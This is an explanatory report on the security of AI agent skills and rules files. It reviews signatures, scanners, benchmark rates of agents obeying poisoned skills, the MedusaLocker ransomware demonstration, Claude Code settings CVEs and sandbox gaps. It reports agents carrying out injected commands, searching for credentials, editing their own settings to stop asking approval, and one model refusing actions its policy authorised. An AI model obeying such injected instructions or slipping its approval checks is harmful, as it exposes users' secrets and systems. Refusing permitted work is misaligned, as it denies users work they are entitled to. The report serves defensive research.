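The study has other limits. The containers had no internet access, so assistants could not check public signature logs, and most installation commands failed because they could not download other packages. The containers also had few tools, so assistants may have lacked the program needed to verify a signature. All nine positive trials came from two of the six projects. Every trial used the same instructions, and vendors have since released newer models.

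Most importantly for instruction files, Shan tested software packages, not skills. An agent might behave differently when it installs a skill, though there is no obvious reason to expect more care. The trials also measured assistants' default behavior, and an assistant may well check a signature if the user explicitly asks.

Shan concludes that the runtime should perform the check before every installation, which seems right. Verifying a signature is a fixed calculation with a definite answer, so a program can do it every time with very little computation. A model may forget the check, misread the result or follow an instruction in a hostile file to skip it. Spending more on the model did not help either, as Claude Fable 5 cost about $1.00 per trial, the most of any model, and opened nothing in 50 trials.

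Automatic checks would still need records to examine, and in earlier work on 30 supercomputing and quantum projects, Shan found only two with signed releases and one with a build attestation. Users could install very little if a runtime refused every unsigned file, but if it accepted unsigned files, an attacker could leave the signature out. A practical compromise is to record which publishers normally sign their files and refuse unsigned updates from them.

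### Valid signatures and stolen credentials

A valid signature shows that someone used the publisher's key, but that person may have stolen it. Similarly, an attacker who steals an account that can change the source code and start the official build can get a genuine build attestation for their own version. The attestation accurately names the project and the build system, so a verifier will find nothing false in it.

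Attackers already steal the accounts this would require. Shan cites a 23 September 2025 alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, about an attack on npm that spread through package maintainers' accounts. In the TrojanPony campaign, an attacker used a stolen access token to put malware into a real developer's repositories. Neither case establishes that the malicious files had valid provenance records.

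Publishers can make it harder to attack through a stolen account by requiring a second person to approve each release. The attacker would then need two accounts, though many skills have only one author. After an attack, investigators can use provenance records to find every file that came from the stolen account or the affected source.

Provenance records are more useful against clones, if the user knows which publisher to expect. A record for one of the Paperclip clones would have shown the attacker's GitHub organisation, and a runtime set to accept only Paperclip's real organisation would have rejected the clone. But a user who saw a green tick next to a nearly identical name could easily have trusted the clone more.

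A repository takeover is harder to recognise because the names stay the same. The record shows the change only if it also includes an identifier that the new owner can't acquire, such as a permanent account number or the original owner's key.

### What scanners catch

Scanners work best on things that look suspicious wherever they appear, such as known malware, invisible characters and links to unusual downloads. Some scanners also use a language model to judge whether the prose is written to misuse the agent. Scanning stops many careless attackers, and it is quick enough for a marketplace to check every new version.

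Scanners have had serious failures so far, however. The marketplace skills.sh listed one of the TrojanPony clones with passes from three scanners. Scanners that look for similar signs will tend to miss the same skills, so three passes may be weaker evidence than they seem. A pass also applies only to the version the scanner examined, so a marketplace should attach it to a hash of that version and remove it when the content changes.

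To judge a scanner, a user needs to know what share of malicious skills it flags (its detection rate) and what share of harmless skills it flags (its false-alarm rate). The Snyk team's scan of ClawHub provides neither rate, because the team confirmed malicious skills only among those the scanner had flagged and did not check every flagged skill.

The same team found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, which gives a rough idea of how often the scanner raises false alarms. If all 100 skills were harmless, it raised no false critical alarms, but with a sample of 100 the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Popular skills may also be more polished than average and so less likely to trigger a false alarm.

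Even a low false-alarm rate matters a lot when malicious skills are rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The two shares of malicious skills below come from published counts.

| In a marketplace of 100,000 skills | If 1.9% are malicious | If 0.16% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 1,900 | 160 |
| Malicious skills caught | 1,805 | 152 |
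| Malicious skills missed | 95 | 8 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,962 | 1,997 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 48% | 7% |

The scanner is equally accurate in both columns, but about 13 of every 14 warnings in the second are false. Reviewers who see mostly false warnings may start to dismiss them. If the marketplace automatically blocks every flagged skill, it keeps out 152 malicious skills and nearly 2,000 harmless ones. A stricter scanner would catch a few more attacks but also flag more harmless skills.

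### What human reviewers can and cannot see

A person can notice that a request makes no sense for a particular skill, even if no scanner has a rule against it. But reviewing the million published skills at ten minutes each would take one person more than 90 years of full-time work, so marketplaces can have people review only some of them, such as those that a scanner has flagged or that are becoming popular.

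Reviewers also don't always see what the model receives. VirusTotal's study of skills submitted to its service found that some malicious skills hide instructions from reviewers. Invisible characters can hide text, and so can formatting. Websites usually show a SKILL.md as a formatted page, which can leave out text that the model still reads. Reviewers should examine the raw text with unusual characters made visible. They should also open every file in the folder, since the harmful instructions in the Paperclip clones were in a separate setup guide.

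Even with the full text, a reviewer needs to know what the skill is for. An instruction to read saved passwords is normal in a skill that moves a user's accounts to a new password manager, but alarming in one that fetches the weather. Whether an instruction is acceptable sometimes also depends on the user, as with the backup server in *SKILL-INJECT*.

Scanners catch some malicious text inside otherwise legitimate skills, so Red Hat slightly overstates the problem when it describes such text as the one part of a plugin with no automated defence. But no scanner can settle these ambiguous cases from the skill alone, because doing so requires information about the user that the file doesn't contain.

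This is a good reason to divide the work between the marketplace and the user's company. The marketplace can report facts that are the same for everyone, such as which files a skill reads and which addresses it contacts, and the company can compare them with what it wants the skill to do. A verdict of "safe" is much less useful to the company, because the marketplace had to guess how people would use the skill.

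### What each check establishes

These checks work best together because each one verifies something different. A company might review a skill, pin the reviewed version and have the runtime confirm the hash whenever it loads the files.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pin that the runtime compares with the files | The files are identical to the approved version | Whether the approved version was safe, and what linked pages contain |
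| Pin without a comparison | The runtime requested the approved version | Which version it installed |
| Approval tied to a name | Someone once approved a skill with this name | Whether the skill has changed since |
| Approval tied to a hash | Someone approved this exact content | Whether they understood what else the agent could do (A − D) |
| Provenance record checked against the expected publisher | The publisher's key or build system produced this file | Whether a thief was using it, and whether the publisher is honest |
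| Provenance record that nobody checks | Nothing | Who produced the file |
| Scanner pass | The scanner found no sign of danger that it recognises in this version | Unfamiliar attacks, and instructions whose harm depends on the user |
| Human review | The reviewer found nothing harmful in the text they saw | Hidden text, unopened files and later changes |

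## How often do agents follow a malicious instruction file?

In published experiments, agents followed malicious instruction files in 0% to about 97% of runs. The rate depends on the model, the runtime, the wording of the attack and what the researchers counted as success. Most of these figures come from models that vendors have since replaced. Newer models resist known attacks much better, but most of the evidence for this concerns hostile text in web pages and other data, not instruction files.

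### Obvious and ambiguous instructions in skills

*SKILL-INJECT*, the benchmark that Schmotz and colleagues released in February 2026, covers 23 skills for work such as editing documents and handling payments. The researchers wrote 30 obvious injections that no agent should carry out, such as deleting all the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. Another 41 were contextual, meaning their harm depends on the user's situation, as with the backup server described earlier. They paired the injections with ordinary user requests to make 202 tests, 76 obvious and 126 contextual.

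In each test, an agent in an isolated container received a normal request and a poisoned skill to help complete it. A second language model examined the agent's output, files and command history to judge whether the agent had carried out the injected instruction. The researchers ran the contextual tests with no policy, with a warning that forbade the action, and with a policy that authorised it.

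| Model | Obvious | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
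| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

The percentages show how often each agent carried out the injected instruction. In the last column, carrying it out is the correct response. The paper's text gives a higher range for contextual tests without a policy (41% to 79%) than its detailed results, so these figures are approximate.

Haiku 4.5 followed obvious injections least often, but it also completed only about 65% of the users' tasks in the contextual tests without a policy, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5. Its low rates may be partly due to runs that failed before reaching the hostile instruction.

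Warnings helped every model in the table, though Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5.2-Codex carried out forbidden actions less than half as often as it did without a policy. Each injection had its own warning, however, and a company's general security policy might not address the action so directly.

Opus 4.5 had the opposite problem. It sometimes treated the authorisation itself as a prompt injection, so it refused actions that the policy explicitly allowed. These refusals protect a user whose system prompt an attacker has altered, but they would also stop a company from using a skill to make its own backups.

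The location of the hostile text mattered too. Agents carried out 62.8% of the obvious injections when the attack was in a script, compared with 53.7% when it was in SKILL.md. The agents had often run the script without reading it. In tests with three models, adding a hostile sentence to the skill's description raised the average rate for contextual injections from 38.7% to 52.8%.

Models did better when they were asked only to review the skill and say whether they would recommend it. Sonnet 4.5 approved 10.3% of the poisoned skills and Opus 4.5 approved 4.4%, while both approved more than 90% of the clean ones. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini still approved 35.3% of the poisoned skills. These results suggest that a separate review before installation is more reliable than expecting an agent to notice a problem while it works, though how reliable depends on the model doing the review.

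### Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and the three judges

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) tested two agents available to engineers at Transurban, a toll-road company. The researchers took 471 shell commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack techniques for testing security software. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skills. Each skill presented its command as a required setup step.

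The researchers gave each agent 120 seconds to build a simple web app in a folder that contained one of these skills, and the runtime approved all actions automatically. After they excluded runs with no usable output, 5,629 runs remained. The attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI (using Gemini 3 Flash) and 71.6–74.0% of runs with Qwen Code (using Qwen3-Coder-Plus). The rates varied little with the model that had written the description.

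The study counted a run as a success if the agent said it would run the command, even if there was no evidence that it did. A separate check found evidence of execution in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the restricted test environment, but in their preliminary runs, 120 seconds was enough for the agents to reach the setup step and either run the command or decline. The 96% is therefore good evidence that Gemini CLI accepted the instruction, but weak evidence of how often it would have run the command.

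Three small language models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, judged whether the attack succeeded in each run and had to quote a line from the agent's output as evidence. Software rejected a vote for success if the quotation was invented or contained only a refusal, and the majority decided the result. A final rule also counted a run as a success if the agent's output clearly stated that it would run the command but two judges had missed this. The lower figure in each range comes from the majority vote alone, and the higher one includes this correction.

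The judges broadly agreed about Gemini CLI, but not about Qwen Code:

| Judge | Gemini CLI runs judged successful | Qwen Code runs judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Majority | 95.5% | 71.6% |

Yang and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.51 for Gemini CLI and −0.06 for Qwen Code. A study with only one judge could have reported from the same transcripts that Qwen Code obeyed in 22% of runs or in 95%, depending on the judge.

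Taking a majority vote doesn't fully solve this problem, because Llama nearly always voted yes on Qwen Code and Mistral usually voted no, so Gemma often had the deciding vote. That is why the majority figure is so close to Gemma's, and a different third judge could have changed it considerably.

The figure is more credible because one of the researchers labelled 180 of the disputed Qwen Code runs without seeing the judges' votes, and agreed with the majority in most cases. The resulting estimate was 70.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 65.6% to 75.7%. Part of the disagreement arose because Qwen Code often mentioned the setup step and then began the web app without saying whether it would run the command.

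Agents explicitly recognised the attack in only 112 runs, or 1.99% of the total. In most of the other runs where the attack failed, the agent never mentioned the setup step or mentioned it and moved on. Qwen Code also skipped the command 74 times because it seemed irrelevant to the web app. An agent that avoids an attack in this way offers little protection against a version that fits the task better.

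Qwen Code accepted 84.7% of commands meant to avoid detection, such as ones that turned off system logs, but only 38.5% of those that sent data elsewhere. Gemini CLI accepted about 96% of each type.

### Rules files in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

The main experiment on rules files is an older study, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Its test system, AIShellJack, inserts hostile instructions into rules files and records the commands that the agent runs. The experiment used 314 instructions, also based on Atomic Red Team, and five public software projects. The agent had to reorganise the project's code, and every command was approved automatically.

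With Cursor choosing the model, the attack succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On one of these projects, the researchers also compared Cursor with GitHub Copilot:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Both products ran the same model and read the same hostile files, so the difference probably comes from the runtime, for example from the instructions it adds or how it presents the file. Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, but with 314 tests per combination, chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

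AIShellJack counted an attack as successful even if the agent's commands only partly matched the expected one. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the software had classified 99.1% correctly. In about nine out of ten successful attacks, the agent had fully carried out the harmful action.

The attack's success depended heavily on its wording and little on the user's request. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, two versions with less text to justify the action succeeded 0 and 1 times, while two others succeeded 17 and 19 times. A weakly worded attack can therefore produce a low success rate even when the agent is unsafe.

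The agents also filled in details that the attacker had left out. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that followed an instruction to find cloud credentials. It began by searching the whole disk, judged this inefficient and narrowed the search to the user's home folder. With an ordinary malicious script, the attacker would have to anticipate where the files might be.

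A later review, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), misreports these results. It gives 84% as the success rate for stealing data and 41% for gaining lasting access to a computer. The original paper reports 55.6% and 62.7% for those categories. The 84% and 41% are the highest and lowest overall rates across the tested projects and products.

### Why the rates differ so much

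The same model can produce very different rates in different studies. Running in Gemini CLI both times, Gemini 3 Flash carried out 62.2% of the obvious injections in *SKILL-INJECT* but accepted about 96% of the commands in Yang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different hostile instructions and defined success differently.

Researchers have also begun to automate attacks. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) report that automatically generated malicious skills succeeded in about 81% of tests on average across four models, and in about 29% on the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Plainly inserted malicious commands never succeeded on any of these models.

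| Study | Runtimes | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues, obvious injections | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A judge found that the agent had carried out the instruction | 8.5–68.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini CLI, Qwen Code | The agent said that it would run the command, or had run it | 71.6–96.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | The agent ran a matching command | 41.1–84.1% |
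| Jia and colleagues, four main models | Claude Code | The agent ran the attacker's script | 47.0–97.2% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the products, because no two studies used both the same attacks and the same measure of success. Comparisons within one study, such as the one between Cursor and Copilot, are more useful.

Yang et al. and Liu et al. let the agents act without asking for approval, which is realistic for many developers but removes the user's chance to refuse a suspicious command. Their rates are therefore likely to be too high for users who read every request carefully, and more accurate for those who accept requests out of habit.

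All these studies also start with the malicious file already in place. They don't measure how likely a user is to install it.

### Have newer models become less obedient?

Models released in the second half of 2026 are much better at resisting known attacks, at least in Anthropic's published tests of indirect prompt injection. These tests appear in its system cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's abilities and risks.

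Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. It consists of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked against several models. The chance of a successful attack on Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, it was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

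Without additional safeguards, the success rate of attacks in web browsers also fell, from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, according to Anthropic's July 2026 card for the newer model.

These gains are smaller if attackers adapt. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, since a real attacker could rarely practise on the exact target. The probes in the table are software that checks the results of an agent's tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on those results.

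| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% |

A safety filter redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from a response by Opus 4.8. The filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so these results don't establish that Fable 5.1 is more resistant. Because users receive answers from both models, the combined rate describes their risk better than the rate for Fable 5.1 alone.

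The strength of the attacker also explains why Claude Opus 5 appears more likely to follow malicious instructions than the older Opus 4.6. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a programming environment failed. Seven months later, the stronger attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts against Opus 5. A 0% success rate can quickly become outdated when someone builds a better attack.

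None of these system-card results directly measures how often agents follow a malicious skill or AGENTS.md file. The gains may not carry over to these files, because defences against injected instructions work poorly on files that consist of instructions, as described earlier.

More direct evidence is mixed. The drop to about 29% in *SkillJect* suggests that some models had become more resistant to poisoned skills by the first half of 2026. But Forever Security's October tests in the Downloads folder still found high rates of compliance for both Codex and Claude Code. Claude models clearly obey known injections in outside data less often than they used to, but there is not yet enough evidence to say the same about instruction files.

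### From one run to a whole company

A low rate per run can still mean a high risk for a company that runs agents many times. Suppose ten employees install the same poisoned skill and each uses it ten times before someone removes it. If the agent obeys the hostile instruction in 1% of runs, and each run is independent of the others, the chance that it obeys at least once in those 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

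If an agent obeys the malicious instruction with probability p in each run, the chance that the attack succeeds at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This holds if the agent loads the skill every time, p is the same for every employee, and no other safeguard stops the action.

The least realistic assumption is that the runs are independent. The employees have the same file and probably the same runtime and model, so an attack that fails once is more likely to fail again. In the extreme case, all 100 runs have the same outcome, and the company's risk is no higher than that of a single run.

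| Chance of obedience in one run | Company's risk if all runs have the same outcome | Company's risk if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 16% | 16% | Over 99.9% |

The 16% is close to Opus 4.5's rate for obvious injections in *SKILL-INJECT*, while the other two are only illustrations. The true risk probably lies between the two columns. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so the formula's estimate was fairly accurate for ten attempts but much too high for 100.

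The annual risk also depends on how likely the company is to install such a skill. If that chance is 10% a year, the risk in the 1% example falls to between 0.1% and 6.3%. If someone had noticed and removed the skill after ten runs instead of 100, the 63% would have been less than 10%.

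## How does the software running the agent change the damage?

The runtime determines what an agent can do once it has accepted a hostile instruction. In a chat assistant without tools, a poisoned skill can do little more than produce a misleading answer. On a build server, the same skill could steal the keys a company uses to publish its software. The runtime also determines whether anyone can refuse an action before it happens, and whether the effects outlast the session.

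### One poisoned skill in five runtimes

Suppose an attacker changes the meeting-minutes skill in two ways. SKILL.md now contains an instruction to send a copy of the minutes to an outside address, and check_dates.py also searches the computer for saved passwords and uploads them. The table shows the damage these changes could do in a typical setup of each runtime.

| Runtime | What loads automatically | Who can stop an action | Secrets within reach | What lasts |
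|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without tools | Usually nothing, so the user pastes in the text | The user, who has to carry out any action | The conversation | Whatever the user copies or the product remembers |
| Vendor-hosted sandbox | Skills from the user's account and the project | Mostly the vendor's network limits | Uploaded files, project code and connected accounts | Changes saved to the project, and the skill itself |
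| Terminal or editor agent | Personal and project skills, instruction files and settings | The user, if the runtime asks | Everything the user's account can read | Any file the agent can change |
| Unattended build server | The project's skills, instruction files and settings | Nobody during the run | Keys for publishing and running software | Stolen keys and published software |
| Pipeline of several agents | Each agent's own files, plus messages from other agents | Often only the person who reads the final result | The combined access of all the agents | Shared files and instructions passed to other agents |

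A chat assistant without tools can't run the script or send the email. It could still leave a decision out of the minutes, or show a link that leaks private text if the user opens it.

In a vendor-hosted sandbox, the script runs, but on a machine without the user's saved passwords. Anthropic's comparison of isolation options describes this setup for Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run in a virtual machine. By default, a session can connect only to a list of permitted sites. A separate server keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine and issues more limited credentials for the project, so the script can't steal the full token, though it can still read the minutes and the project's code.

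Running the next session on a new machine doesn't remove a poisoned skill that is enabled for the user's Claude account or saved in the project. According to Anthropic's skills documentation, cloud sessions load skills from both places but ignore skills stored only on the user's computer.

A terminal agent without a sandbox runs the script with the user's own access, so the script can find the passwords. Claude Code also lets a skill include commands that run before the model sees the skill's text, for example to insert a list of recent changes, so the model can't refuse them. An administrator can switch this feature off. Docker's *Skills*, the documentation for a competing runtime, Docker Agent, describes a more cautious design. When Docker Agent loads a local skill, the skill's embedded commands go through the normal approval rules. It never runs embedded commands in skills fetched from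 the internet.

Some agents have been able to remove their own limits. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, that let hostile text in a bug report make the agent edit its own settings and stop asking for approval. Microsoft patched it in August 2025.

On a build server, nobody is present to answer questions. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a new folder, but it skips this check in non-interactive runs, according to Anthropic's security documentation. Even if the server deletes its files after each job, a stolen publishing key works until someone revokes it, and a malicious release can reach every customer.

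Companies can still require a person's approval before an agent's changes can reach the most valuable secrets. By default, GitHub requires human approval before automated workflows run on changes made by its Copilot coding agent, because those workflows may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this step. Without this step, developers find out sooner whether the agent's code passes its tests, but they can no longer stop a workflow before it starts.

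An unattended agent can also be stricter than one with a user present. The March 2026 documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents with Claude, describes programs that deny every tool not on an approved list if they have no way to ask a user for permission. This suits a narrow job such as formatting minutes. Building and testing arbitrary software requires a much longer list, which gives a poisoned skill more tools to misuse.

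In a pipeline, one agent might write the meeting minutes, a second might turn the open tasks into work orders, and a third might carry them out on a company's live systems. The first agent, which loads the skill, may have few permissions. But if the skill makes it write a malicious task into the minutes, the second agent may turn that task into a work order, and the third may carry it out with access the first never had.

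Li and colleagues suggest giving messages between agents the authority of a user's request instead of the higher authority of a skill. This may still be too much, since agents normally do what users ask. It would be safer for the third agent to accept only certain kinds of work order, regardless of what the minutes contain. Li and colleagues found no documented case of an attack spreading between agents through a skill in real use. The AgentWorm experiments are the closest example, but they took place on an isolated network.

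Splitting work between agents doesn't automatically limit the damage. Docker Agent can run a skill in a sub-agent, which has its own conversation and returns only its final answer. But by default the sub-agent inherits all of the main agent's tools, so a poisoned skill has the same powers as it would in the main agent, and the main agent sees less of what it did.

### What the specification fixes and what it leaves open

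The specification fixes some properties of a skill, so they are the same in every runtime. A skill's instructions are ordinary prose, nothing separates them from data, and a skill doesn't have to declare everything it will access. The runtime determines where scripts run, how isolated they are, and which files and sites they can reach. This split between specification and runtime is the main distinction in Li and colleagues' comparison of skills with earlier extensions. A claim such as "skills can read your passwords" is therefore incomplete without the name of the runtime and its settings.

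The two groups of properties affect each other. A runtime can confine a skill to a sandbox, but Li and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether the sandbox is restrictive enough, because nobody had to specify what the skill needs.

They also treat the trust model, in which one lasting approval covers everything a skill does, as fixed by the Agent Skills specification, which is doubtful because the specification doesn't define when a runtime should ask for approval. A runtime could ask before every command, or again after every change to the skill, and still follow the specification. Runtime makers can therefore narrow the consent gap without waiting for a new specification.

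The specification has one field that deals directly with permissions. It is called allowed-tools, and it lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". The field is optional and experimental, and the specification warns that support may vary. Suppose the author of the meeting-minutes skill lists only the tool for reading files:

| Runtime | Effect of the line |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The agent can read files without asking until the user's next message, and all other tools remain available under the usual rules |
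| Agent SDK, March 2026 documentation | None |
| Agent SDK, November 2026 documentation | The agent can read files without asking, and the line does not restrict other tools |
| Docker Agent, when the skill runs in a sub-agent | The sub-agent loses all the other tools it would have inherited |

Li and colleagues write that Claude Code applies the field and the Agent SDK does not read it. That matches the March documentation, but according to Anthropic's current page, the field now works in SDK sessions for project and personal skills.

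The remaining difference is more serious, because the same line can have nearly opposite meanings. A user could reasonably take it as a promise that the skill will only read files, which is roughly true in a Docker sub-agent. In Claude Code, the line removes a prompt without restricting what the skill can do, so a malicious author would want to list as many tools as possible. Anthropic's skills documentation advises users to review a project's skills before they trust its folder, "since a skill can grant itself broad tool access".

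Claude Code has a separate field, disallowed-tools, that removes tools while a skill is active. It helps an honest author prevent accidents, but an attacker would leave it out. Users who want a dependable limit have to set one in their own permission rules.

### The MedusaLocker demonstration

In late 2025, the security company Cato Networks showed how much a single approval could cover in Claude Code. *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes how the researchers added a small helper function to Anthropic's open-source skill for making animated GIFs. The function appeared to tidy up each finished image, but it downloaded a script from the internet and ran it.

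The researchers installed the altered skill in a controlled test environment and approved its use. The downloaded script then ran MedusaLocker, a real piece of ransomware, which encrypted the test machine's files without a second prompt or a warning. Cherny reports that this worked even in Claude's strictest mode, which asks the user to approve new code that Claude writes.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to the way skills load, since a script's source code doesn't have to enter the model's context. The original accounts suggest a different problem. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) reports that Claude reviewed the code in the skill but couldn't see the code that the skill would download later. Making the model read every script first would therefore not have been enough on its own, though a suspicious reviewer could still have asked why a GIF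 tool needed to download and run anything.

The modification took little skill. Cherny told Axios that she had asked Claude Code itself where in the skill to put it.

Cato reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025 and published it on 2 December. Anthropic replied that skills are meant to execute code, that users see a warning first, and that users are responsible for using only skills they trust. Cherny agrees that skills need to run code but objects to how much a single approval allows. The warning read that Claude "may use instructions, code, or files from this Skill", and most people would not expect that to include a program from outside the skill.

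The same skill would do less harm in a more restrictive runtime. Without network access, the helper could not download the ransomware. Claude Code's optional sandbox would ask the user before letting the helper connect to a new site. If the user agreed, the ransomware could still encrypt the current project, but by default it could not change files elsewhere on the computer. Someone with a recent copy of the project could recover fairly easily.

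### Project settings that took effect too early

Claude Code keeps a project's settings in a file inside the project folder so that a team can share them. Anyone who can change the project can therefore change how Claude Code behaves on other people's computers. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws that their team at Check Point Research found in how Claude Code handles these settings. The severity scores and version numbers below come from The Hacker News (2026).

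| Flaw | Severity out of 10 | When the settings took effect | Reported | Fixed | Advisory published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks (no CVE number in Check Point's account) | – | After the user agreed to proceed | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 (version 1.0.87) | 29 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | 8.7 | Before the user could answer | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 (version 1.0.111) | 3 October 2025 |
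| CVE-2026-21852 | 5.3 | Before the user could answer | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 (version 2.0.65) | 21 January 2026 |

The hooks flaw involved commands that a project can set to run when a session starts. According to the trust prompt, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so the researchers expected a second prompt. Instead, their test command opened the calculator as soon as they agreed to proceed. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

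CVE-2025-59536 let a project run commands before the user had chosen whether to trust it. A project can list MCP servers, and Claude Code starts each one by running a command. The researchers found that the project's settings could also approve those servers in advance. When they started Claude Code, their test command opened the calculator while the trust prompt was still unanswered. An attacker could have run any other command in the same way and taken control of the computer. Since the fix, Claude Code doesn't start any MCP server until the user has agreed.

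In CVE-2026-21852, a malicious project could change the setting for where Claude Code sends its requests, replacing Anthropic's address with an attacker's. Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the prompt, and each request contained the user's API key, which gives access to a paid Anthropic account. Claude Code now sends nothing until the user agrees.

The lower score for this flaw may understate the harm to a company. The attacker can't run commands on the victim's computer, but can use the key to open files that a whole team shares on Anthropic's platform. Donenfeld and Vanunu even obtained copies of files that the platform does not normally let users download. The attacker could also delete files or run up the account's bill.

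Li and colleagues include the hooks flaw in CVE-2025-59536 and write that its commands ran before any trust prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu show that the flaw had a separate advisory and that the command ran after the user had agreed. The timing affects the remedy, because a clearer prompt can help only if the user sees it before the command runs.

As with the hooks described earlier, the model played no part in these attacks. The fixes still rely heavily on the trust prompt, since a malicious project's settings can take effect once the user accepts it.

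### What each protection costs

Folder trust prompts usually take one click for each new project. But someone who needs to work on a project has a strong reason to accept, and the prompt may not explain the risk. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Claude Code once warned about a project's MCP servers and offered to continue without them, but that version 2.1 replaced this with a general safety question. It also reports that Gemini CLI listed the servers, Cursor's command-line tool warned about them without listing them, and Copilot's command-line tool only asked whether to trust the folder. A detailed prompt takes longer to read but gives the user more information for the decision.

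The prompt also has to appear before anything dangerous happens. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes another flaw, besides those Check Point found, that let code run before the user clicked "trust".

Command approval lets the user approve or reject individual actions. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a system that treats types of tool differently and lets the user approve something and not be asked again. Approval requests interrupt the user, and Anthropic's sandboxing documentation warns that they lead to approval fatigue. Claude Code's auto mode avoids most of these interruptions by having a classifier, rather than the user, review actions. Anthropic describes the classifier as checking each action rather than isolating the agent, so a harmful action that it misses can still use all the agent's access.

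Rules based on the text of a command have a similar weakness. Copilot's command-line tool normally limits the agent to the current folder, its subfolders and a temporary folder. But it identifies the files a shell command will touch by looking for text that resembles a file path, and GitHub warns in its documentation that this method has limitations.

A sandbox instead relies on the operating system to enforce limits, whatever the command looks like. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer's files, but they can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved sites. If the poisoned check_dates.py ran there, it could probably find saved passwords but could not send them to a site the user had not approved. Anthropic explains that both limits are necessary because an agent without network limits could send out private keys, and one without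 file limits could alter the system to regain network access.

This sandbox has gaps, some of which exist to keep it usable:

- It covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's own file tools, MCP servers or hooks.
- It checks the name of a site but not the encrypted content, so a script could send stolen files to an approved site such as GitHub.
- If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user to let it run outside.
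- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without it.

Administrators can close the last two gaps, but some work then becomes harder. Docker doesn't run inside the sandbox, so a developer who needs it has to list it as an exception. Other tools need access to more sites or folders, and each addition increases what a poisoned skill can reach. Users may also be able to loosen a company's limits. According to University of Vermont guidance, they can override the sandbox's restrictions on reading files, but not an administrator's permission rule that denies access.

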